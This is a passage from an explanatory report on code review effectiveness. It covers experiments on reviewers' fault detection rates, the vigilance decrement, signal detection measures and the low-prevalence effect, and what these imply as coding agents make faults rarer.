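| Fregnan and colleagues | Missing instruction | 50 of 106 (47%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2021) | Ordinary boundary fault | 76 of 146 (52%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2021) | SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) |
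| Braz and colleagues (2021) | Negative amount accepted | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2022), ordinary instructions | Outdated password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2022), ordinary instructions | Password in log file | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2022), asked to look for security issues | Outdated password protection | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2022), asked to look for security issues | Password in log file | 19 of 41 (46%) |

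The recent figures could be too low for a working team, because the volunteers had never seen the code before and had nothing at stake. They could also be too high, because the researchers excluded people who gave up or hardly tried, and every fault was visible in the lines on the screen. By contrast, a reviewer of the infusion pump's one-line edit would have had to look beyond it to find the newborn mode.

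### How much reviewers differ

In Basili and Selby's experiment, individuals found anywhere from 0% to 100% of a program's faults. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each program had only 6 to 12 faults. Even if everyone had the same 50% chance of finding each fault, scores would have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 27 points, so differences between people, programs and techniques may also have contributed.

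Experience explains little of the variation between reviewers. Years in the profession correlated at only 0.22 with the number of faults found. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, experience made no significant difference to whether reviewers found either fault, and those who found one were no more likely than others to find the other. A company therefore can't rely on one senior engineer to catch every fault.

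Reviewers' own estimates of their thoroughness are also unreliable. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study believed, on average, that they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found 50%. Those who thought they had done well after reading code generally had, but estimates made after testing from the specification were unrelated to the results.

A second reviewer helps most with faults that are moderately hard to find. If each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching a fault, at least one of two reviewers will catch it 75% of the time, and at least one of three will catch it 88% of the time. But if each reviewer's chance is 3%, as it was for the password in the log file, even a group of ten would catch it only about a quarter of the time.

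### What reviews achieve in practice

Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013. Finding defects was a main reason for reviewing, but most comments concerned style, minor improvements and questions about the code's purpose, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). That paper argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, so its summary may stress the weaknesses of human review. But Czerwonka and Greiler, drawing on their experience at Microsoft, similarly argued in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that reviews often miss functional problems serious enough to block a change.

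Moritz Beller and colleagues (2014) classified more than 1,400 changes that programmers made during review in two open-source projects. About three-quarters made the code easier to maintain, and a quarter fixed something that didn't work. An earlier study by Siy also found that maintainability problems made up 75% of the defects found in review, according to *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026). On Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws, according to research that Braz and colleagues cite.

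Clearer code is useful, partly because the next reviewer can see faults in it more easily. But regulated companies use review records mainly as evidence that software does what it should, and functional defects are a minority of what reviewers fix.

These proportions don't include the defects that reviewers missed. If tests had already removed most functional faults, even a perfect reviewer would comment mostly on style.

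### The 400-line limit

Guides to code review often advise people to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than about 500 lines an hour. Much of this advice goes back to a study of programmers at Cisco, the network equipment maker, by SmartBear, which sells code review software and had Cisco as a customer. According to *Case Study*, a profile of Cisco's use of the software, the study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

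SmartBear's software recorded how many lines each review covered, how many hours people spent on it and how many defects they logged. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's own article on the results, reports that defects found per line fell sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. Fast reviews also seemed to find fewer defects. A blog post by Conley quotes the finding that defects found per line were below average in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour. Ganssle, an engineer who reviewed SmartBear's book on the study, noted "tremendous variability" in how fast people read.

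SmartBear's article omits the statistical methods and the handling of controls, referring readers to the book. A more basic problem is that nobody assigned change sizes or reading speeds, and large changes differ from small ones in more than size. A 1,000-line change may mostly rename a variable, while a 50-line change may rewrite a difficult calculation. The small change would then yield more defects per line even if reviewers read both equally well.

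Slow reviews could also log more defects because finding defects slows reviewers down. A reviewer who finds five defects has to stop and describe each one, which lowers the number of lines read per hour. Slow reviews would then contain more logged defects even if reading slowly had no benefit.

Other evidence doesn't point to a sharp limit at these numbers. Aetna's inspectors achieved their 82% while covering 539 statements an hour in the code meeting, which is above the limit. Basili and Selby's programs were all under 400 lines, and participants spent hours on each, yet the readers missed nearly half the faults. A limit is still a sensible precaution because people can only read so much code, and it gives a reviewer grounds to send back a 4,000-line change. But a company that stays under it has little evidence that its reviewers catch most faults.

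### Why defects per line is not a detection rate

The number of defects a reviewer finds per line depends on both the reviewer and the code, so measuring the reviewer's performance requires knowing how many defects the code contained. Suppose two reviewers each read a different 1,000-line program and find ten defects. If the first program contained 12 defects and the second contained 50, the first reviewer caught 83% and the second caught 20%.

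SmartBear has said that reviewers who keep to its limits can expect to find 70% to 90% of defects. The Cisco records can't support that figure by themselves, because they count only the defects that people logged. For the same reason, a drop in logged defects after a team adopts a coding agent is hard to interpret. The agent may be writing better code, or the reviewers may be reading it less carefully.

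One way to know the total number of faults is to plant them, as the experimenters did. Another is to count the faults that turn up later, as at Aetna, but this misses faults that never surface and so overstates the share that the review caught.

A team can also estimate the total number of faults from the overlap between two reviewers who work separately. Suppose Ana finds ten faults and Ben finds eight, four of which are also on Ana's list. Ben caught 40% of the faults Ana found, so his eight are probably about 40% of all the faults, which makes the total about 20. Together they found 14, so about six remain. The method fails when some faults are hard for everybody to find, because two reviewers who find the same easy faults will appear to have found nearly everything.

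### Files at the end of the list

GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. To test whether this order matters, Fregnan and colleagues swapped the first and last files for about half of the participants. When the file with the discount fault came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the fault, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. For the missing instruction, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

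The researchers also examined 219,476 pull requests in popular Java projects. Files listed later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after allowing for the size of the change and whether the file was a test.

Rahman and colleagues looked for the same effect in 330,343 pull requests. Each additional file lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would cut those odds by roughly 60%. They also checked whether reviewers missed more faults in later files. The share of files that needed a bug fix in their next pull request rose from 56.7% for the first file to 61.5% for the thirtieth.

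That is a very small effect, and the measure is rough. The researchers counted a fault as missed if, in the next pull request that changed the file, the description of the edit included a word such as "fix" or "error". More than half of all files met that test, probably far more than had faults a reviewer could have seen. Files in pull requests of two or three files also met it more often than those in pull requests of about ten, contrary to what the usual advice to keep reviews small would predict.

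The controlled experiment is therefore the better evidence that order can matter, although it showed a clear effect for only one of two faults. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They may have been tiring, an effect related to the vigilance decrement that psychologists find in long monitoring tasks. Or they may have been holding too much of the earlier code in memory, or wanting to finish. When asked afterwards about the discount fault, 73% said its position had made no difference to whether they found it.

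## Why does attention decline during repetitive checks?

People who watch for rare events usually miss more of them as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it is one possible reason why file order mattered in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues. Much of the decline seems to come from people becoming more reluctant to report targets and from moments of inattention. It is less clear that they also become worse at recognising targets. But most of the evidence concerns simple displays. Code stays on the screen and reviewers set their own pace, so their attention probably declines less steeply than a radar operator's.

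### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Mackworth's experiment, published in 1948, used a much simpler display. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes a blank clock face on which a black pointer moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inches instead, and the observer had to press a key. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) reports that this double jump happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 steps.

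Among observers who watched the clock for two hours, detections fell sharply from the first half-hour to the second, then more gradually until the end. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter from the US National Research Council, puts the early drop at about 10%. In later experiments with other displays, the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. These are group averages, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow such a smooth curve.

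Mackworth also tested ways to prevent the decline. Observers who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered fully. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched, and after an hour they received a call urging them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the call came.

Another group watched a second board, which supposedly showed an aircraft entering a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be especially alert and expect more signals at that point, but the instruction made no difference. Telling code reviewers at the start that a program is safety-critical may likewise do little to keep them alert an hour later.

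### Sensitivity and criterion

An observer who starts missing targets may have become worse at recognising them (lower sensitivity) or may want more evidence before reporting them (a stricter criterion).

Suppose every change gives a code reviewer some degree of suspicion. Faulty changes usually arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but some faults look innocent and some sound code looks odd. The reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty changes and the average for sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold is midway between the two averages, and it rises as the reviewer demands more evidence.

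Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H, the share of faulty changes the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sound changes the reviewer objects to:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.80 becomes 0.84, and 0.10 becomes −1.28. The formulas assume that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for faulty and sound changes.

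The table shows a reviewer at the start of a session and two ways in which the hit rate could later fall to 65%.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, if more reluctant to object | 0.65 | 0.05 | 2.03 | 0.63 |
| Later, if worse at telling faulty from sound | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.45 |

A reviewer who has become reluctant to object flags fewer changes, whether faulty or sound. False alarms therefore fall along with hits, and d′, which measures how well the reviewer distinguishes faulty changes from sound ones, barely changes. If false alarms stay at 10% while hits fall, the reviewer has become worse at telling them apart. A company that counts only escaped defects can't distinguish these cases, because the number of missed faults is the same in both.

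The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Suppose the company wants the reviewer to catch 80% of faults again. The reluctant reviewer only has to lower the threshold for objecting, and would then object to about 12% of sound changes, close to the original 10%. The less sensitive reviewer would have to object to about 20%. With 980 sound changes, that is roughly 200 false alarms, compared with 98 originally.

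A company could lower reviewers' threshold for raising doubts by rewarding them when they do. Observers detect more targets when the payoffs favour reporting them, according to See. The company could also ask reviewers how confident they are and have someone else check the approvals they are unsure of. These steps would help much less with a reviewer who has lost sensitivity. Such a reviewer needs a rest, code that is easier to read, or a replacement.

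In laboratory tasks, observers tend to be cautious. In an experiment in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, participants detected an average of 64% of targets and responded falsely to only 1% of other events. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 2.93 and their average response bias (c) was 1.07, so they distinguished targets from other events well but were biased towards not responding.

### Do observers really lose sensitivity?

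Psychologists have disagreed about this since 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that observers only became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague reported a fall in d′. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute from there. By 1977, Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had concluded that observers consistently adopt a stricter criterion over time. Significant falls in d′ were less common and were about 20%, similar to the fall from 2.12 to 1.67 in the table.

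See and colleagues challenged this view in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies covering 138 combinations of task and conditions. In the vast majority, sensitivity fell between the first and last parts of the session. The average effect size was 0.71, meaning the fall was 0.71 times the typical random variation in the scores. See and colleagues concluded that people lose sensitivity in many kinds of task, including some that earlier researchers had thought were unaffected.

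Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these losses are statistical artefacts. When observers become more cautious, both hits and false alarms should fall, but false alarms can't fall much if they were already near zero. Suppose caution alone lowers hits from 80% to 65% while false alarms stay near zero. The calculated d′ then falls by 0.46, the same amount as for the less sensitive reviewer in the table, even though the observer's ability hasn't changed.

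To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. A second group also saw words for creatures without four legs, and these led to more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to targets with responses to these words alone, people became more cautious over time but their sensitivity didn't fall. When the researchers pooled all the non-targets, sensitivity appeared to fall.

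Other researchers have disputed this argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it ignores much of the older literature. The argument mainly addresses short, easy tasks, so it doesn't rule out a real loss of sensitivity in longer or harder ones.

Lapses of attention can also distort the results. Suppose the reviewer from the start of the session later approves a quarter of changes without taking them in, but judges the rest as well as before. Hits fall to 60% and false alarms to 7.5%. The formulas give a d′ of 1.69 and a c of 0.59, so the reviewer looks both less able to spot problems and more reluctant to flag them, even though the only change is that they didn't take in some of the code.

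Researchers can distinguish lapses of attention from reduced sensitivity and greater caution by varying how obvious the targets are. An observer who misses even blatant targets probably wasn't paying attention. Using this method, McCarley and Yamani (2021) found reduced sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses. Other researchers applied it to a larger dataset and found greater caution and more lapses, but no fall in sensitivity. McCarley and colleagues also found no change in sensitivity in a newer study, cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*.

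The evidence therefore better supports greater caution and more frequent lapses as the causes. Lapses need a separate remedy, because a lower threshold for reporting faults or more training in recognising them won't help with code the reviewer didn't take in.

### What makes the decline larger or smaller

Attention usually declines more steeply when events, both targets and non-targets, come faster. In laboratory studies, around 5 events a minute is slow and 30 is fast. The effect persists when researchers keep the proportion of targets constant, so a smaller share of targets doesn't fully explain it.

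People can become less able to detect signals when a task is fast and requires them to hold information in memory. Parasuraman (1979) had people listen to sounds at 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to decide. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, which they had to compare with a standard held in memory. All the groups became more cautious, but sensitivity fell only in the group that did the memory task at the fast rate.

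The 1995 meta-analysis found a more mixed pattern. When events came faster, sensitivity declined much more in two kinds of task: comparing physical features such as brightness from memory, and judging symbols that were fully in view. In the other kinds, it declined slightly less.

Time pressure may explain part of the memory effect. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, had 57 students play air traffic controllers for 40 minutes. A pair of coloured letters appeared every two seconds, and 40 of the 1,200 pairs signalled a collision. One group could decide by comparing the two letters on the screen, while the other had to remember which combination was dangerous. Accuracy declined at similar rates in both groups unless the researchers counted slow answers as errors, in which case it declined more steeply in the memory group.

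This is fairly encouraging for code review, which depends heavily on memory but has no two-second deadline. A reviewer who forgets what a function does can reread it. A long queue of pull requests could still put reviewers under time pressure.

Bright, large or long-lasting targets are easier to catch and lead to steadier performance. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline at all for signals that stay in view. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found only a small loss for stationary signals, nearly all of it within about 35 minutes. Losses were larger for moving or changing signals, and Teichner assumed this was because observers' eyes grew tired.

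Teichner also criticised the data. Most studies gave participants little practice and didn't establish how well they could detect the signal when fresh. None of the studies met his original standards, so he relaxed them to have anything to analyse. He even described the decline as "more presumed than established". Researchers have replicated the decline many times since, but his criticisms give reason to distrust precise figures from the early experiments.

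Making a task more complex can either worsen the decline in attention or reduce it. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used tasks with 6 to 36 sources of signals and saw little or no decline over several hours, although their observers still missed many signals.

Breaks help, even when they are shorter than Mackworth's. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Feedback on performance can also reduce or eliminate the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues add that people do better when they control the pace, and that rewards improve performance only briefly.

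### Rival explanations

According to resource-depletion theories, watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than the observer can replace them. Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people rated vigilance tasks as mentally demanding, although the tasks looked easy. Harder tasks and lack of sleep tend to worsen the decline in attention, as these theories predict.

But it isn't clear what the resource is. Some researchers suggest glucose, the brain's main fuel, yet low blood sugar hasn't consistently impaired sustained attention. The effect of Mackworth's telephone message is also hard to explain, since a few words of encouragement could hardly have restored a depleted resource. Perhaps the brain holds some energy in reserve and uses it only when the task seems worth the effort.

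According to underload theories, the decline instead comes from boredom, because a monotonous task gives the mind too little to do and attention drifts to other thoughts. People do report more wandering thoughts as a session goes on, and they sometimes perform better when researchers make the task more varied or add a second one.

The high workload ratings are evidence against underload, although a dull task may feel demanding because it takes effort to stay focused. It is also hard to tell whether mind-wandering causes the missed targets, because people might stop trying first and let their minds wander afterwards.

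A newer group of theories attributes the decline to a change in how worthwhile the task seems. According to these theories, people keep the same mental capacity throughout but continually weigh the task against other uses of their attention, mostly without noticing. Watching for something that almost never happens soon seems like a poor use of attention. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe two recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline. These theories also easily explain the telephone message.

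The theory explains less well why the performance of wartime radar operators declined even though they badly wanted to find submarines. It also doesn't easily explain why rewards have only a short-lived effect. The theory is also hard to refute, because whenever performance drops, its supporters can say that the task had come to seem less worthwhile.

According to resource-control theory, which combines these ideas, mental resources stay constant but people gradually lose the control needed to keep those resources on the task, so their minds wander. The evidence is mixed. One study found no loss of control over time, and another found only a weak link between losing control and missing more targets.

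Expectations may also explain why observers become more cautious about reporting signals. Teichner noted that experimenters usually let people practise with far more frequent signals than in the test. Participants then start the test expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate write that an analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation.

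If that is right, part of the decline seen in the laboratory shouldn't appear within a code reviewer's working day. Someone who has reviewed code for years already knows that most changes are sound. They may be reluctant to flag defects even at the first pull request of the morning, as research on rare targets would suggest, and any further shift may take place over months.

These explanations are compatible. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 students do a driving-based tracking task while watching for targets. Different measures of performance declined at different times, and they concluded that overload, underload and shifting priorities all contributed. Some researchers have proposed that a moderate workload is best. One experiment found a decline under light and heavy workloads but not under moderate ones, though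 later studies haven't always replicated this result.

The theories suggest different remedies. If reviewers run out of mental resources, shorter sessions should help. If they are bored, they need more to do, such as predicting what the code will output before running it. If they doubt that reviewing is worth the effort, finding a real fault now and then may help more than a break.

### How much of this applies to code?

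The biggest difference between the laboratory task and code review is how long the target lasts. Observers who looked away during a double jump missed it, whereas a wrong number in a pull request stays there. Broadbent's finding about lasting signals is therefore probably the most relevant laboratory result, and it suggests that reviewers' vigilance should decline little.

But the fault stays in view only until the reviewer moves on. Suppose a reviewer's mind wanders while they scroll past a faulty pressure threshold in an infusion pump's alarm code. They can reread the line, but only if they notice the lapse. If they approve the change instead, they have missed the fault, just as an observer misses a jump.

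Reviewers also have to understand the code, and few vigilance experiments require anything like the reasoning needed to judge the pump's threshold. The nearest category in the 1995 meta-analysis is slow tasks that use symbols and depend on memory. Their average effect size was 0.78, slightly above the overall average, but only three of the 138 conditions were of this kind. The symbol tasks were also much simpler than reviewing code. In one, people had to spot a zero among blurry digits.

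Reviewers also work far more slowly than laboratory observers. Even a slow laboratory task presents about five events a minute. A reviewer who approved 30 small changes an hour, which is too fast by most standards, would still handle only one every two minutes. The findings on fast event rates therefore provide little evidence about ordinary code review.

They may matter more to the security analysts described in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, who watch for attacks on computer networks by sifting through large numbers of automatic alerts, most of them false alarms. Code review could come to resemble this work if coding agents send a reviewer a constant stream of small, similar changes.

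Medical experts are in some ways a closer comparison to code reviewers. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people examining mammograms did not lose sensitivity over time. They suggest that high stakes may have helped, but the stakes were also high for the radar operators, whose performance did decline. A better explanation may be that a mammogram stays in view, as code does.

Hancock, a critic of this research, argues that the decline happens largely because people are made to watch something they didn't choose to watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance also become worse at detecting critical events. Code reviewers can usually choose when to start and stop, but may have little choice about how much they review.

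Breaks should help code reviewers, because they help in many kinds of task and most of the theories can explain why. Reviewers' attention should also lapse, since people's minds wander when they read. Growing caution about objecting is plausible too, because an objection takes effort to write and may start an argument, while an approval takes one click, which gives a tired reviewer a reason to let a doubtful line pass. The 20-to-35-minute timetable is much less likely to apply to code review.

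Evidence from code review itself is limited. If Fagan's inspectors had lost attention as quickly as Mackworth's observers did, most of the loss would have come long before Fagan's two-hour limit. The inspectors may have stayed attentive longer because they worked as a group.

In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, moving the discount fault from the first file to the last cut its detection rate from 61% to 36%, which lowers z(H) by about 0.63. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, d′ fell by 0.63. If z(F) fell as much as z(H), d′ didn't change and c rose by 0.63. The detection rates alone can't show which of these happened, or how much of the drop came from reviewers spending less time on the last file.

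A better test would place the same faults early in some reviewers' sessions and late in others', and give every file the same reading time. It would count objections to correct code as well as missed faults. It would also include a few obvious faults, because a reviewer who misses those late in the session has probably stopped reading.

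## Why are rare errors missed more often?

Reviewers may also miss faults because faults are rare. In experiments, people miss a larger share of the targets they are looking for when those targets are rare than when they are common, even with unlimited time to search. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. If the effect holds for code, reviewers will miss a growing share of faults as coding agents improve and faults become rarer.

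### Searching for tools in cluttered pictures

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known experiment in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects that resembled X-rays of baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

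*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a later review from Wolfe's laboratory, describes 2,000 trials at the low rate, which it gives as 2%. Only 20 to 40 of those pictures contained a tool, depending on which rate is correct, so the 30% figure is rough. Participants also raised fewer false alarms as they missed more tools.

Wolfe's experiment is closer to code review than Mackworth's clock test, because the volunteers could look at each picture until they answered.

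The effect seems to get worse as targets become even rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, a 2014 study, used data from a phone game in which players screen baggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* reports that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity.

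This matters for code because reviewers look for many kinds of problem at once. They may find something to improve in most changes, usually style, yet see a particular kind of serious fault only once a year. The infusion pump's forgotten newborn mode could be such a fault.

### Screeners and radiologists

Professionals show the effect too. Wolfe's laboratory found it in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists who examine cervical cells for cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when the hazards become rare.

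In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists at an urban hospital by slipping 100 old mammograms under fictitious names into the daily screening over nine months. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but they were added so gradually that only about 1% of all the cases did. Nine months after that, six of the hospital's 14 breast radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours.

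The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. This argument isn't entirely convincing, since people may also be more careful when they know that someone will score them. But a test that varied only prevalence would have been impractical, because radiologists would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer, and they could hardly read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory.

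Laboratory studies of radiologists have had mixed results. In 2003 Gur and colleagues found that the prevalence of disease made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy, but they used a measure that can stay the same when radiologists merely become more reluctant to report disease. When they reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence had shifted with prevalence.

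### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

Wolfe and Van Wert explain the effect with two decision criteria: how much evidence a person needs before reporting a target, and how long they search before deciding there is none. A code reviewer might therefore let an odd-looking line pass, or stop looking for other copies of the pump's alarm threshold before reaching the one that matters.

There is strong evidence that people adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare, meaning they need to be more certain before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Professionals' criterion shifted about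 as much as novices' did.

The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues also couldn't obtain usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

Eye-tracking studies support the idea that people stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. But people still missed many targets when Wolfe's group penalised them for answering too quickly, so haste is at most part of the explanation.

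Both mechanisms may have been at work in the mammography study. The false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory session and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the criterion c rose from −0.28 to 0.16 and that d′ fell from 1.79 to 1.37. Ending searches early could lower d′ in this way, because readers can't report a cancer in a part of the image they didn't examine.

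### How much evidence should a reviewer require?

Demanding more evidence of a fault when faults are rare is partly rational. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out that it makes sense to look hard for lions on the Serengeti but not in Minneapolis, because the same brown, furry shape is much more likely to be a lion on the Serengeti.

In signal detection theory, the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if a code change were faulty than if it were sound. Suppose a reviewer notices an unusual number in a change, and such numbers appear in 20% of faulty changes and 2% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 10.

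Multiplying this ratio by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of changes that are faulty, gives the odds that this change is faulty. The reviewer should object when those odds, weighted by what is at stake, favour objecting. Rearranged, the rule is to report a fault when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The second bracket is 1 if the stakes are equal, and 0.01 if a faulty change matters 100 times as much as a sound one.

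| Share of changes that are faulty | Threshold with equal stakes | Threshold if faulty changes matter 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 1.99 |

If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad, the reviewer should object to the odd-looking number when half of all changes are faulty, because this change then has a 91% chance of being faulty. When 5% are faulty, the chance is only 34% and the reviewer should let it pass. But if a fault could kill a patient and a false alarm takes up an engineer's afternoon, the reviewer should object at every fault rate in the table.

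The radiologists demanded stronger evidence in the clinic than in the laboratory session, as the rule requires, but not by much. Their error rates imply that they required a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 in the session and 1.2 in the clinic, whereas the rule gives 1 and 99 if both kinds of error matter equally. In the clinic, they therefore acted as if an error on a cancer mattered about 80 times as much as an error on a healthy case. The comparison is rough because no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory session. Still, it suggests that people can miss many more targets when targets are rare without being unreasonably reluctant to report them.

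The rule is harder to apply in code review because the reviewer bears much of the burden of objecting, while patients or customers suffer most of the harm from a missed fault. Changing the reviewer's incentives might help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets reduced the low-prevalence effect, although prevalence still influenced people more than reward did.

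### What happens when the author improves?

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 changes a year and 5% are faulty. It then adopts a better coding agent, and the share falls to 0.5%. The miss rates below are invented, but they rise by about as much as in the experiments.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 500 | 50 |
| Share of faults that reviewers miss | 10% | 30% |
| Faults caught | 450 | 35 |
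| Faults that escape | 50 | 15 |
| Changes reviewed for each fault caught | 22 | 286 |

Faults fell tenfold, to 50, but the number that escaped review fell only by about a factor of three, to 15. If reviewers had still missed 10%, five would have escaped. The company is safer than before, and even if reviewers missed all 50 faults, no more would escape than before. However, reviewers now catch 70% of the faults instead of 90%, and they read 13 times as many changes for each fault they catch.

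More code could cancel the improvement. If the agent also produced ten times as many changes, they would contain 500 faults again, and reviewers who missed 30% would let 150 through, three times the original number. This assumes reviewers could read 100,000 changes as carefully as 10,000.

Objections also become less reliable as faults become rarer. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions. If 30% of the functions were faulty, 12.1% of their rejections would be of correct code, and if 10% were faulty, 34.7% would be. By the same arithmetic, if 1% were faulty, about 85% would be. At that rate, most objections from a human reviewer with the same error rates would be wrong, and the reviewer might well start raising fewer.

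*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking very accurate AI output can cost more than checking less accurate output. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who show that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. The worked case supports a weaker claim, that the cost per fault caught rises. The company could still spend the same total on review and let fewer defects through.

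Adding reviewers may help less than it seems to, because when faults are rare, all the reviewers can become reluctant to report one. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. In code review, by contrast, one objection can usually hold up a change, so a second reviewer should catch some extra faults if the two work separately. In one of Wolfe's experiments, having two people search together did not improve detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

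### Are these errors just slips of the finger?

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) argued that people often see the rare target but press the wrong key. After hundreds of pictures without a target, answering "no" becomes a habit, and people press the key before they can stop themselves.

They had 20 young adults search for tools among other objects. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

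| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before correcting their answers, the group with the extra key had missed 27% of the rarest targets, about as many as the other group. Almost all the corrections were of misses, and after them the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance.

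The experiment shows that slips can explain much of the effect in a fast task, where people answered in under three seconds on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would matter in radiology, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. But six years later, Evans and colleagues found more misses at low prevalence among radiologists. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* also cites later work in which letting people correct their answers made little difference when the task was hard.

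Code review is slow and hard, so slips probably explain few of the errors that reviewers miss. Slips could matter more when a reviewer approves many tiny changes in a row, particularly if the software merges each change as soon as the reviewer clicks.

### Does the effect depend on feedback?

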